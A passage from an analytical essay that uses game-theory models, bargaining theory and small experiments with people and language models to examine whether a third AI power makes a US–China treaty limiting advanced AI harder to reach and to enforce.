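| Any number, if one is certain to deploy | 0% | 12.5 |

The bottom row shows the serious problem for a treaty between the United States and China. If a third state will build the technology anyway, both remain exposed to the danger the treaty was meant to remove, even if both comply. Each might then prefer to build it first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the popular version of this reasoning, "if we don't build it, then they will", and notes that "they" can be any of several companies or China. The premise is true if even one of them would build it, so the argument becomes harder to refute as the number of candidates grows.

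A careless third state would be worse still. If a government believes that its own system would be safer than a rival's, deploying first reduces the danger, and Tan adds this reduction to the benefits of winning. In the example, a rival whose system is 70 per cent likely to be safe, instead of 80, adds 100 to a state's benefit from deploying. That is ten times the cost of deployment, so the state would go ahead even if the technology had no other value. More rivals make it more likely that at least one looks careless. Governments also tend to think well of their own precautions, so several could reason this way about one another.

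### Why shared danger can still restrain states

Unlike Tan, Abraham and colleagues conclude that a large enough risk of disaster makes mutual restraint between two states stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing. The states in Abraham and colleagues' analysis choose whether to accelerate before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing and take their rival's acceleration as given.

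The two results are compatible. In the example of Abraham and colleagues' game given earlier, a state whose rival accelerates gains 2 by accelerating too, whether the cost of disaster is 1 or 3. The cost cancels, as it does in Tan's model. It matters only when the rival holds back, because then the state can still avoid the disaster. A third state that is sure to accelerate removes that possibility. If one accelerating state is as dangerous as three, the other two are back in a prisoner's dilemma, however great the danger.

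But one accelerating state may well be less dangerous than three. Suppose that each state that builds the technology has a separate 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. One builder creates a risk of 20 per cent, while three create a risk of 49 per cent. Two states that stayed out would remove more than half of the risk, even if they could not stop the third. Tan's game excludes this possibility because it ends with the first deployment. Roussel and colleagues mention the same limitation in their model, since a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) adds cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

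Restraint can also help by improving the odds that a careful state wins. If one state races regardless in the extension of Roussel and colleagues' model to three equal states, the other two can still sustain a pause when C is at least 7.3, because either of them might still win safely. That threshold is much higher than the 2.5 needed when all three are willing to pause.

If a determined third state needs ten years to build the technology, a treaty between the other two still delays the danger by up to ten years, which they could use for safety research or for persuading the third to join. Tan accepts that states would weigh the catastrophe again if they knew from reliable monitoring that no rival could deploy for a long time. The cancellation is therefore strongest when the third state is determined, is close to success, and would settle the outcome for everyone with its system.

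### What happens when competitors copy success

The models so far assume that states calculate their best choices. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. The players race in groups. Safe players take precautions that lower their payoff and move at normal speed, while unsafe players move faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Some players start out safe but turn unsafe if others do.

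In a short race, where the final prize outweighs any income along the way, the outcome depends on the probability of a setback. Let v be the speed of unsafe players relative to safe ones. Everyone is better off if all are safe, as opposed to all unsafe, when the probability of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/v. This threshold is the same for any number of competitors. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only when the probability exceeds

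1 − 1/(v × N × H),

where N is the number of competitors in each race and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, all-round safety is the better outcome once the probability of a setback is above 33 per cent. For safety to win out, it has to be above 78 per cent with two competitors, 88 per cent with three and 94 per cent with five. In between, players drift into unsafe behaviour although they would all do better without it. The reason is that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe player, who then wins the prize.

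This result is derived for three or more competitors, and it agrees in direction with most of Armstrong and colleagues' results. It fits the treaty question less well. The setback in the main model affects only the unsafe player, whereas the catastrophe a treaty is meant to prevent would affect everyone. Han and colleagues also tried versions in which safe rivals share in the loss, and the thresholds for short races did not change. But those rivals lose at most what they have earned in the race, much less than a state would lose in a catastrophe. There are also too few AI powers, and too few races, for governments to learn by copying the winners.

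Safe play does much better in long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize. This fits the earlier point that states find restraint easier when they expect the breakthrough to be far off.

### Experiments with people and language models

In 2026 researchers began to test these ideas on real people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which pairs of people recruited online played companies developing a technology. The analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which advanced the company by one step, or unsafe development, which advanced it by one and a half steps and earned more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front won a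 prize, but the more often it had chosen unsafe development, the more likely it was to lose everything. The maximum probability of this loss was 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that cautious people would make safer choices. The data supported neither prediction. Further analysis found that when the two companies were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, because the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed.

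If states behaved like the players in the experiment, a third competitor would be one more state that could provoke the others, and at least one state, often two, would always be behind the leader. But every race in the experiment had only two players, so it provides no evidence of what a third would do. The experiment also leaves out the risk of a shared catastrophe, since only the winner could suffer a loss.

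Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, did vary the number of players, but the players were language models. They adapted the same game for larger groups and ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, making 6,120 decisions in all. Every company in a race used the same one of two small OpenAI models. The share of unsafe choices was as follows:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
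|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the difference between the two models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. In separate two-player races, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development between 50 and 58 per cent of the time, depending on the risk level. The jump to 84 per cent with a third player cannot safely be attributed to that player, because Pham and colleagues did not match the two-player races with the larger ones. Adding players also reduced each player's share of the income from every round and lengthened the prompt, and the study ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size. Pham and colleagues therefore do not claim to have measured an effect of group size.

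Such models may also be responding to the game's wording rather than playing the game. When the researchers described a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse, unsafe play rose by 51 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98 for GPT-5.4-nano. When they quizzed another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time.

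Neither experiment is strong evidence of how governments would behave. A government can consult experts, spy on its rivals, negotiate with them and threaten them, and its leaders may expect to die in the catastrophe they are weighing, whereas the participants were anonymous and stood to lose a bonus. Most of the mathematical models assume that players respond mainly to the size of the risk, and the experiments are better evidence against that assumption.

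Role-playing games resemble diplomacy more closely but allow less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions, held between 2020 and 2024, of Intelligence Rising, a game in which four or more governments and companies compete to develop advanced AI. The facilitators recall that players usually formed blocs along national lines, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese ones with China, so a race with many competitors tended to become a race between two. The losing bloc often resorted to military action to stop the other from deploying its AI. The roles probably encouraged the split into two blocs, since they were typically the American and Chinese governments and companies from those two countries. A session with an independent third government, able to join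 either side or neither, would better test the effect of an extra competitor.

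## Whether three states can find terms they all accept

Three AI powers might each prefer some treaty to a race and still fail to sign one, because no single set of terms suits all three. Political scientists use the term "bargaining range" for the set of terms that every state prefers to no agreement. The states can haggle over where to settle within a wide range, but even good diplomacy won't produce a treaty if the range is empty. Most of the theory is about war, but much of it also applies to an AI race, which is another wasteful way of deciding who gets what.

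### Why two states always have a range

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states do not agree on the likely result in advance and avoid the losses. Suppose two states dispute $100. A war would cost each state $20 and give each an even chance of taking the whole sum, so each would gain $30 on average (half of $100, minus $20). Both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

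Let p be state A's chance of winning a war against state B, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. A accepts any share above p − a, and B accepts any deal that gives A a share below p + b. The range of shares both accept is a + b wide, so such a deal exists whenever war has any cost to either state.

Fearon gives two main reasons why wars happen anyway. States hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, so they may misjudge where the range is. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain that both would like. Fearon doubts that it matters much if a prize seems impossible to divide, because states can add money or link one issue to another. Powell (2006) goes further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that even if only one state can have the prize, both would rather draw lots, with the same odds as a war, than fight. The obstacle is that the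 loser might not honour the result.

Commitment is hardest when power is about to shift, because the rising state would promise not to exploit its future strength but nobody could hold it to the promise. In Powell's simplest case, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and a rival's chance of winning will soon rise by Δ. A state that cares enough about the future fights now if Δ(1 − d) is greater than d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. AI could plausibly cause a shift that large, and so could a treaty that let followers catch up.

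### How a third state can empty the range

*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) finds that three states may have no terms they all accept, even when they have full information and can commit perfectly. In its model, the states dispute a single policy, represented as a point on a line, and each state loses more the further the policy is from its ideal point. Any state can attack either of the others, and the remaining state can join the war or stay out. A state's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength of the states fighting. The winner moves the policy to its own ideal point, which affects the remaining state even if it stayed out.

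An offer between two states must meet two conditions, because each state must prefer it to fighting the other. With three states, the offer must meet six conditions, because each state must prefer it to fighting either of the other two.

For example, let the line measure how loosely the world limits AI, from 0 (a complete halt) to 1 (no limits). State 1 wants 0, state 2 wants 0.2 and state 3 wants 1. Their strengths are 1, 1 and 3, and war would cost them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. If states 1 and 3 were alone, state 3 would win three wars in four, so the average result of a war would be 0.75. State 1 would accept anything up to 0.85 and state 3 anything down to 0.65, so both would accept any terms between 0.65 and 0.85.

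With state 2 present, and assuming for now that outsiders stay out of wars, the six conditions are:

| Possible attack | Average policy after the war | What the attacker would accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 on state 2 | 0.1 | At most 0.2 |
| State 1 on state 3 | 0.75 | At most 0.85 |
| State 2 on state 1 | 0.1 | At most 0.9 |
| State 2 on state 3 | 0.8 | Anything |
| State 3 on state 1 | 0.75 | At least 0.65 |
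| State 3 on state 2 | 0.8 | At least 0.7 |

State 1 now accepts nothing above 0.2 and state 3 accepts nothing below 0.7, so no policy satisfies both. State 2 would accept anything up to 0.9, so its own demands don't prevent a deal. There is no agreement range because state 1 now has a weaker opponent to fight.

But at these costs, the outsiders would join the fighting. If states 1 and 2 fought alone, the result would be 0.9 away from state 3's ideal point on average. By joining, state 3 reduces its expected loss to 0.46, including the cost of fighting. A war among all three would produce an average policy of 0.64, so state 1 would now accept up to 0.74 to avoid it. State 1 would also join a war between states 2 and 3, which makes attacking state 2 less attractive to state 3 and lowers the minimum state 3 would accept to 0.65. A bargaining range therefore reopens, from 0.65 to 0.74, but it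 is less than half as wide as the range states 1 and 3 would have without state 2.

A third state can also keep the peace by threatening to join a war. Gallop gives the example of Taiwan, where China tolerates the status quo partly because it expects the United States to intervene in an invasion. The threat is not always enough. In another example, the three states' ideal points are 0, 0.1 and 1, their strengths are 1, 3 and 1, and their costs of war are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. State 3's readiness to join a war between the others raises the highest value state 1 will accept from 0.175 to 0.36, but state 3 insists on at least 0.4, so there is still no deal.

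### How far the result applies to AI

In Gallop's simulations, the range of terms that all three states accept is rarely empty. Of 6,888,000 combinations of ideal points, strengths and costs, 75,051 (about 1.1 per cent) ended in war. War was more common when the states wanted very different policies and when their strengths were similar. The 1.1 per cent figure does not predict how often real negotiations would fail, because the simulation tried every combination on a grid. *Dyads, Rationalist Explanations for War, and the Theoretical Underpinnings of IR Theory* (2015), Gallop's doctoral dissertation, extends the model to more states and finds that the result holds and often becomes stronger.

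Real disputes follow the same pattern. Among disputes in which states threatened or used force, about 2 per cent of those between two states became wars, compared with about 10 per cent of those with three and 15 per cent of all those with more than two. The extra states may not have caused the wars. Allies and neighbours have more reason to get involved in a dispute that is already serious or about something important, and a war that has already started can draw in others.

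For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that the winner of a war between two states also sets the third state's policy. State 1 holds out for 0.2 because it expects to settle the world's AI policy by fighting state 2, while state 3, the strongest of the three, stays out of the war. It is hard to imagine the United States adopting whatever AI policy emerged from a war between China and a middle power.

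An AI race is more like a single contest that everyone enters. If that is the only alternative to a treaty, some terms will be acceptable to every state, however many states there are. Suppose a race would end at one of the states' ideal points, each with some probability, and a mediator offers the average of those points, weighted by the probabilities. This offer is no farther from any state's ideal point than the race's outcome would be on average. Every state therefore does at least as well under the offer, and also avoids the losses from racing.

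The ability of some states to act without the others can therefore leave no terms that all three would accept. Two AI powers might pool their research against a third, or force the weakest to stop. Such alliances can't form when there are only two powers, so the third state matters mainly because it makes them possible.

### When two can combine against the third

Gallop finds that if three states are dividing a good rather than choosing a policy, there is always a division they all prefer to war. A simple example suggests why. Suppose three states have strengths of 50, 30 and 20 and hold the same percentages of the good. If the state with 30 fights the state with 20 for their combined 50 per cent, it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect to end up with 30 per cent on average. It already has that much, so the losses from fighting would leave it worse off.

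Coalitions can upset this. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three people who share power in an authoritarian regime. Any two can combine to remove the third, and may then turn on each other. If all three are equally strong and a side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its strength, two members acting together beat the third 80 per cent of the time. Each of the two can therefore expect 40 per cent of the prize instead of 33 per cent.

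Polborn and Polborn do not let members make concessions to avoid a fight, but concessions might not help in this case. Any two members can expect to win 80 per cent of the prize between them by attacking the third, so each pair would need at least that much to have no reason to attack. That adds up to 240 per cent across the three pairs. Each member belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to only 200 per cent under any division of the prize. At least one pair therefore always has a reason to attack, unless each member would lose about 7 per cent of the prize or more by fighting.

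Polborn and Polborn also find that coalitions are more tempting when the three are closer to equal in strength. If that holds for states, a third AI power that had nearly caught up would make a treaty less stable than one that was far behind. An earlier model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, which Polborn and Polborn summarise, gives more reason for hope. In that model the stronger side always wins, so the weaker partner in any coalition can see that it would be removed next. With strengths of 40, 35 and 25, any two could defeat the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse to join. It is unclear how well either model describes states, which are much harder to remove than members of a junta.

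Ray (2010) reaches the opposite conclusion from Gallop in *Multiple Threats to Peace*. Ray considers a society in which any group can fight everyone else. If the prize is money, there may be no division that keeps every group peaceful, because a small group gains a great deal per head if it wins. If the prize is a public good, such as a policy, a peaceful settlement always exists as long as the winners can compensate the losers. If the cost of effort rises with its square and fighting destroys nothing, groups smaller than a quarter of society would rather fight than accept an equal division of the money, so three equal groups could share it peacefully but five could not.

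Gallop and Ray disagree less than they seem to, because their models have different rules. Ray's model allows compensation, whereas the states in Gallop's can bargain only over the policy itself, which helps explain why policy disputes are dangerous in Gallop's model and safe in Ray's. For an AI treaty, the practical difference is whether a state that dislikes the limits can receive something else in return.

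### Why equal ceilings can be impossible

A state with two rivals may worry that they will act together, and so demand a limit as high as both of theirs combined. Let a, b and c be the limits for states A, B and C. A demands that a be at least b + c, and B demands that b be at least a + c. Adding these together gives

a + b ≥ a + b + 2c,

which is possible only if c is 0. If A and B both insist on matching their two rivals combined, C must have nothing. If C insists too, all three must have nothing. Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age* warns of the arms race that could follow among three nuclear powers, each seeking a parity that they cannot all have.

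A complete ban passes the test, because each state's limit of zero equals the other two states' limits combined. The difficulty arises only when a treaty allows every state some of what it limits.

States could also accept being weaker than their rivals combined. Under equal limits, each of three states would have half of its rivals' combined total, each of four would have a third, and each of n would have 1/(n − 1). Under unequal limits, at least one state would be worse off than that. Each additional AI power therefore requires the others to accept a weaker position relative to all their rivals combined.

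How much this matters depends on who might side with whom. If no two of the three would ever join forces against the third, each needs to match only its strongest rival, and equal limits work. If B and C are firm allies who do not fear each other, A can have 50 units and each ally 25. But each ally would have to accept half of A's limit, and A would be twice as strong as either if the alliance broke down.

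Terms are hardest to agree on when two of the states, B and C, are partly aligned, or might be. A treats them as a bloc and wants a ceiling as high as theirs combined, while B and C see themselves as separate countries and each want a ceiling as high as A's. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* describes a similar deadlock over nuclear weapons and concludes that equal ceilings among three such powers have no "stable resting point".

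A and B can tolerate some uncertainty about which of them C would side with if they agree on the odds. If both think C is equally likely to side with either of them, they can accept equal limits whatever C has, because C's expected help and expected harm cancel out. If each thinks C will probably side with the other, no limits will satisfy both unless C has nothing. A third AI power could therefore make a treaty easier to reach by convincing the other two that it is neutral.

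The problem is also less severe for some AI limits than for weapons. Two allies' warheads add up automatically. Their chips also add up if they use them to run more copies of a model, but two separate training projects of the same size do not produce a model twice as capable. If every state's largest training run is limited to the same size, a third state need not fall behind two allies unless they combine their chips in one project, which the treaty could forbid. The allies could still divide the research and share the results.

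### Three ways to divide a compute limit

Suppose the United States (72 per cent of AI compute), China (about 10 per cent) and a third contender (2 per cent) negotiate limits on how much compute each may hold. They could freeze their present shares, accept equal caps or agree on a ratio.

Suppose the United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning a race, China 30 per cent and the third state 10 per cent, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by racing. If each state values a treaty in proportion to its share of the permitted compute, it will accept any share above its chance of winning minus 10 percentage points.

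| Terms | United States | China | Third state | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest acceptable share | 50 | 20 | 0 | |
| Freeze at present shares | 86 | 12 | 2 | China |
| Equal caps | 33 | 33 | 33 | United States |
| Ratio of 5:3:1 | 56 | 33 | 11 | Nobody |

Here the third state makes agreement easier. The smallest shares the three states would accept add up to 100 per cent minus their combined costs of 30 per cent, which leaves 30 per cent to bargain over. Two states with the same individual costs would have only 20 per cent. But if each of the three overestimates its chance of winning by 15 percentage points, the minimum shares add up to 115 per cent and there is no deal. For any number of states, no deal is possible when their average overestimate is larger than the average cost of the race to each state.

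A freeze favours the leader, so any state that expects to catch up will object. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Toward Trilateral Arms Control*, consider the same options for nuclear weapons and suggest that China might find a freeze less insulting than openly unequal limits, because the text would apply the same rule to everyone. In practice, the limits would still be unequal. States would also rush to buy chips before a freeze on compute began.

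The effect of equal caps on compute depends on their level. A cap at China's present amount would require the United States to give up about 86 per cent of its compute, while the third state could grow fivefold. A cap at the American amount would not restrain the other two states until they had caught up. The United States would have good reason to reject either. The third state might be the strongest supporter of equal caps, since it would gain formal equality with two much larger powers.

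Ratios, which the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 used for battleships, offer the most room for compromise, but they require every state except the leader to accept a lower rank in writing. They are also harder to settle among three states than between two, because each pair has its own ratio. If the United States let China have 4 units instead of 3, a third state with 1 unit would fall from a third of China's limit to a quarter. It might then ask for more, even though its own limit had not changed.

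Kroenig and Massa describe another arrangement that might suit a latecomer. Two leading powers sign a treaty with two caps, and the lower cap takes effect only if the third power freezes its own forces. The United States and China could similarly agree to modest limits on compute and promise to reduce them once the third state stopped expanding its compute. The third state would have a reason to join, and the leaders would not have to make the larger cut before it did.

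### A quantity to divide or a policy to choose

Chips are easy to divide, so three states may be able to settle how many each can hold. But their main aim, preventing a premature superintelligence, would succeed or fail for every country at once. A worldwide threshold for training runs is also closer to a single shared policy than to something states can divide. States that fear extinction will want the threshold low, and states that doubt the danger, or need AI for growth, will want it high. A complete ban would mean that no state had to match two rivals, but it would be the worst possible policy for states that doubt the danger.

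A treaty that sets only a threshold would therefore be closer to Gallop's model, although there would still be terms all three states could accept unless some of them had an attractive way of acting without the others. A treaty that also distributes chips, money or access to AI services gives negotiators something to trade. A sceptical government might accept a low threshold in return for a larger share of the permitted chips or access to other countries' medical AI.

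These benefits would have to continue for as long as the treaty did, which raises Powell's commitment problem again. A leader could stop supplying chips once its rivals had dismantled their projects. A third state that accepted a small share when it was weak could demand a larger one after catching up. Delivering the benefits in stages, as each party carries out its reductions, would limit how much anyone could lose from a broken promise, but it would not help much if power shifted suddenly between stages.

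## Relative gains and the punishment of cheating among several states

Some theories of cooperation imply that a third state makes it easier for states to keep to an agreement, because it makes the other two less anxious about each other's gains and gives a cheat more to lose. But these theories mostly concern deals that benefit the states involved, such as trade agreements, or shared problems that no state can win, such as pollution. A treaty limiting AI would require states to give something up, and a state that cheated might gain a decisive advantage over the others.

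### When states compare their gains

A state cares about relative gains if it judges a deal by how much it gains compared with its rivals. This concern can rule out a deal between two rivals that would benefit both. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but finds that it matters less among three or more.

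An extreme, simplified example (not Snidal's own model) suggests why. Suppose each state cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of all the others. If there are only two states and each gains 1 from a trade deal, the deal is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to each. If a third state stays outside and gains nothing, the average gain of the states other than a given partner is 0.5, so the deal is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to each partner. With three outsiders it is worth 0.75, because each partner pulls ahead of more states.

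The outsider falls behind by 1, so it will want to join. But if it does, all three gain equally and the deal is again worth nothing to them. States with these preferences would therefore form exclusive clubs. Snidal also expects relative gains to affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states dominate, as two or three AI powers would.

Few governments care only about their relative position. If a state also values its own gain, the presence of an outsider can still affect whether it accepts a deal, especially an uneven one. Suppose a state would gain 1 and its partner 2, and the state subtracts 60 per cent of its rivals' average gain from its own. If the partner is its only rival, the deal is worth 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the state refuses. If there is also an outsider that gains nothing, the rivals' average gain falls to 1, so the deal is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the state accepts.

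Snidal's result led to an exchange in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument that states in an insecure world must worry about their rivals' gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the result does not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, changes two other assumptions, so that states compare percentage gains and new states appear when an old one breaks up. Under many conditions, relative gains still inhibit cooperation as the number of states grows. Percentages could matter a great deal for AI. If the United States has 72 per cent of the world's compute and a third contender has 2 per cent, a shipment of chips that would increase American compute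 by 1 per cent would increase the contender's by 36 per cent. The assumption about breakups is less relevant, since a third AI power would probably emerge by catching up. However, an ally leaving the American bloc would have an effect similar to a breakup.

It is also unclear how often relative gains are the real obstacle. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that they block a deal only if a state fears that its partner will use a larger gain to threaten or extort it later, and the two cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance between them. Fearon finds little evidence of such fears in the trade disputes that Grieco and others studied, where governments seem to have been bargaining for a better deal. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) goes further and argues that when states are dividing something,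 all gains are relative. For AI, the fear of later threats is plausible, and states may struggle to find a division that preserves the balance because nobody knows how much power a given advantage will bring.

### When the deal is a sacrifice

Although an outsider encourages two states to make a profitable deal, it discourages them from making one that requires restraint. Suppose two states that care only about relative gains each give up 1. If they have no other rivals, neither falls behind, so neither is worse off. If there is a third state that gives up nothing, each of the two loses 1 while its rivals lose an average of 0.5, so each falls behind by 0.5. The third state gains 1 relative to the other two without doing anything.

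Restraint also makes the world safer, but the outsider enjoys that benefit too. A state that cared only about its relative position would give it no weight at all. Suppose instead that a state subtracts half of its rivals' average gain from its own, and that restraint by two states gives everyone a safety benefit of S. Without a third state, each of the two is willing to give up 1 if S is more than 1. With a third state outside, the sacrifice is worth

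(S − 1) − 0.5 × (S − 0.5),

which is positive only if S is more than 1.5. This calculation is generous to the treaty, since it assumes that the outsider's own AI projects don't reduce the safety benefit.

The example also gives every rival equal weight, but a holdout that is far behind would probably discourage restraint less than one that could catch up during the treaty.

### Threatening to end the deal

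The simplest way to enforce a treaty is to threaten to abandon it if any member cheats. Whether that threat works better with more members depends on what the treaty provides.

Suppose first that restraint costs a state c each year and gives a benefit of b to every state, including itself. If all n states hold back, each gets nb − c a year. A cheat saves c but loses its own contribution to the common benefit, so it gains c − b in the first year. After that the deal ends and everyone gets nothing. Cheating does not pay if δ, the weight a state puts on next year's payoffs, is at least

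(c − b)/((n − 1)b).

With b = 0.6 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.67 for two states, 0.33 for three and 0.17 for five. It falls because a larger treaty is more valuable to each member, so each has more to lose if the treaty ends. A state that cheats gains 0.4 in the first year regardless of the number of members. Once the treaty ends, it loses 0.2 in every later year if there were two members, and 0.8 if there were three.

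A third member can even make a treaty worthwhile when it would not be for two states. If each state gives up 1.5 by restraining itself, instead of 1, two states get a benefit of only 1.2 each from mutual restraint and would rather race. Oye calls this situation deadlock and advises analysts to consider it before asking why states failed to cooperate. Three states would get 1.8 each, which is more than they give up, so a treaty among them would be worth enforcing.

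These results are illustrative and assume that the states are equal, that everyone notices cheating after a year, that all the others then abandon restraint permanently, and that each new member adds as much as the last. The final assumption is especially important. If restraint by three states is worth no more than restraint by two, b falls to 0.4, and with c = 1 the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

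Having more states hurts a treaty's prospects more clearly when they are dividing a fixed prize, such as the economic and military advantages of leading in AI. Suppose the treaty gives each member an equal share, but a member can secretly attempt a breakout, meaning a dash to the forbidden capability before the others can respond. Suppose also that a breakout has a 40 per cent chance of success, however many rivals there are, and that success wins the whole prize while failure wins nothing. Two states would each do better to comply and keep half the prize, but three states would each do better to attempt a breakout, because complying would bring only a third. For all three to comply, the treaty would have to give each at least 40 per cent of the prize, or 120 per cent in total.

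Small changes to these assumptions would make the three-way treaty hold. It would hold if the penalty for a failed breakout were worth just over 11 per cent of the prize. It would also hold if the attempt had a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and the state considered a catastrophe more than two thirds as bad as the prize is good. More rivals might also make a breakout harder. If each rival had an independent 60 per cent chance of catching and stopping it, adding a second rival would cut its chance of success from 40 to 16 per cent.

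### How a long future affects bargaining

Patience helps states keep a treaty, but Fearon shows that it can also make one harder to sign. In his model, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to enforce it. Each prefers a different deal and can hold out in the hope that the other will give in. If they expect the treaty to last, each gains more from getting its preferred deal and loses relatively little from a delay, so both hold out longer.

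In one of Fearon's examples, the states discount future payoffs by 10 per cent a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, they reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average delay is one year. By the same formula, states that discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would take two years on average, which could be a long time during an AI race.

Fearon finds this kind of reasoning in the early Cold War. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. An American government could make the same argument today about China's shortage of chips, even if it would prefer almost any treaty to an endless race.

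A third state can shorten such a standoff. When several states negotiate, one that holds out risks being left out, and Fearon notes that this risk works much like impatience. During negotiations over the Single European Act, a 1980s treaty that deepened the European Community's common market, France and Germany threatened to form their own free trade area when talks with Britain stalled. The United States and China could put similar pressure on a third AI power if they could go ahead without it, but not on a state whose participation was essential, such as the one that makes the chips.

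An uneven deal is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has less to lose by cheating. Limits set in a ratio such as 5:3:1 have this drawback, although a weak state may accept poor terms if it would suffer badly without a treaty.

In many case studies, governments argue more about terms than about cheating. Fearon warns that this does not show that enforcement is easy, because governments rarely negotiate seriously about a treaty they don't expect to be able to enforce.

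### Who would carry out the punishment

A threat to end the treaty works only if the other members would carry it out. With three or more members this is doubtful, because ending the treaty also punishes the members that complied. Oye gives the example of twenty prisoners, any one of whom can get all the others convicted by confessing. Retaliation against a single confession could lead all of them to confess.

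*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows how this can undermine the advantage of numbers. In its model, a state that has cheated makes amends by holding back for a time while the others do not. The others must prefer this punishment to forgiving the cheat and restarting the deal at once. With b = 0.6 and c = 1, the victim in a two-state treaty gets 0.6 a year during the punishment and only 0.2 if it restarts the deal, so it prefers to punish. In a three-state treaty, each innocent state gets 0.6 during the punishment but 0.8 if the deal restarts. Both would rather forgive, and because the cheat can foresee this, the threat does not deter it.

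In general, this kind of treaty can hold at most 1 + c/b states, where c is what a state loses by restraining itself and b is what every state, including itself, gains from that restraint. The limit is 2.67 in the example, and it rises as c grows relative to b. If c is 149 and b is 1, a treaty can hold 150 states, but each ends up only 1 better off. Barrett concludes that large groups can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are small.

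This is a serious problem for AI, because if the United States and China both believed that a race could end in extinction, they would have little reason to resume it after a third state cheated. The greater the danger, the less credible the threat to restart the race as punishment. In the extreme, each state would hold back whatever the others did, so no threat would be needed. Barrett's model treats all states as equal and tests only whether all of them will cooperate, so it does not rule out a treaty in which two states hold back and tolerate a third that cheats.

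A dominant member has a similar problem. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, find that the larger the leading state, the less credible its threat to stop contributing, because it would lose so much of the common benefit itself. In their example, the United States provided almost all foreign aid early in the Cold War, and could credibly make its aid depend on its allies' contributions only after their economies had grown.

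Even if the innocent states all want a cheat punished, each may leave the job to another. Suppose a state loses 1 by imposing a penalty that restores a deal worth 3 to every innocent state. If there is only one innocent state, it will impose the penalty. If there are two, each would prefer the other to do it, as in the game of chicken. If each acts with a probability of two thirds, the other does equally well by acting or waiting, and the chance that neither acts is 11 per cent. With four innocent states, the same reasoning puts the chance that none acts at 23 per cent. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance who will act, but the chosen state would still have to bear the loss.

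### What targeted penalties change

A penalty that falls only on the cheat avoids much of this. In the three-state example, a state that cheats while the other two hold back gets 1.2 a year instead of 0.8. Any penalty above 0.4 a year removes the temptation, and the treaty can continue in the meantime. The innocent states have a reason to impose the penalty even at some loss to themselves, since each gets only 0.2 a year while the cheat is racing but 0.8 once it complies again.

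Stone and colleagues compare the two approaches and find that some states do not contribute when contributors can stop cooperating only by ending the whole arrangement. Every state contributes if contributors can instead exclude just the states that do not, at some loss to themselves. The threat of exclusion is then credible whatever the size of the offender. The leading state in their model prefers exclusion if the loss is small enough.

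An AI treaty could exclude a cheat from some benefits but not from the most important one. Its members could withhold chips, cloud computing, trade or access to advanced models, but they could not deny a cheat the benefit of living in a world where others have held back. The treaty would therefore need to offer enough other benefits for their loss to matter. (Similar measures could put pressure on states that never joined.)

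The cost would also fall unevenly. A ban on chip exports would hurt the state that makes the chips much more than one that only buys them, so the others might have to compensate it. Governments sometimes make a collective penalty more credible by accepting losses themselves. Stone and colleagues point out that the United States organised sanctions more successfully after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it imposed a costly grain embargo, than after the crackdown on the Solidarity movement in Poland, when it was unwilling to impose one.

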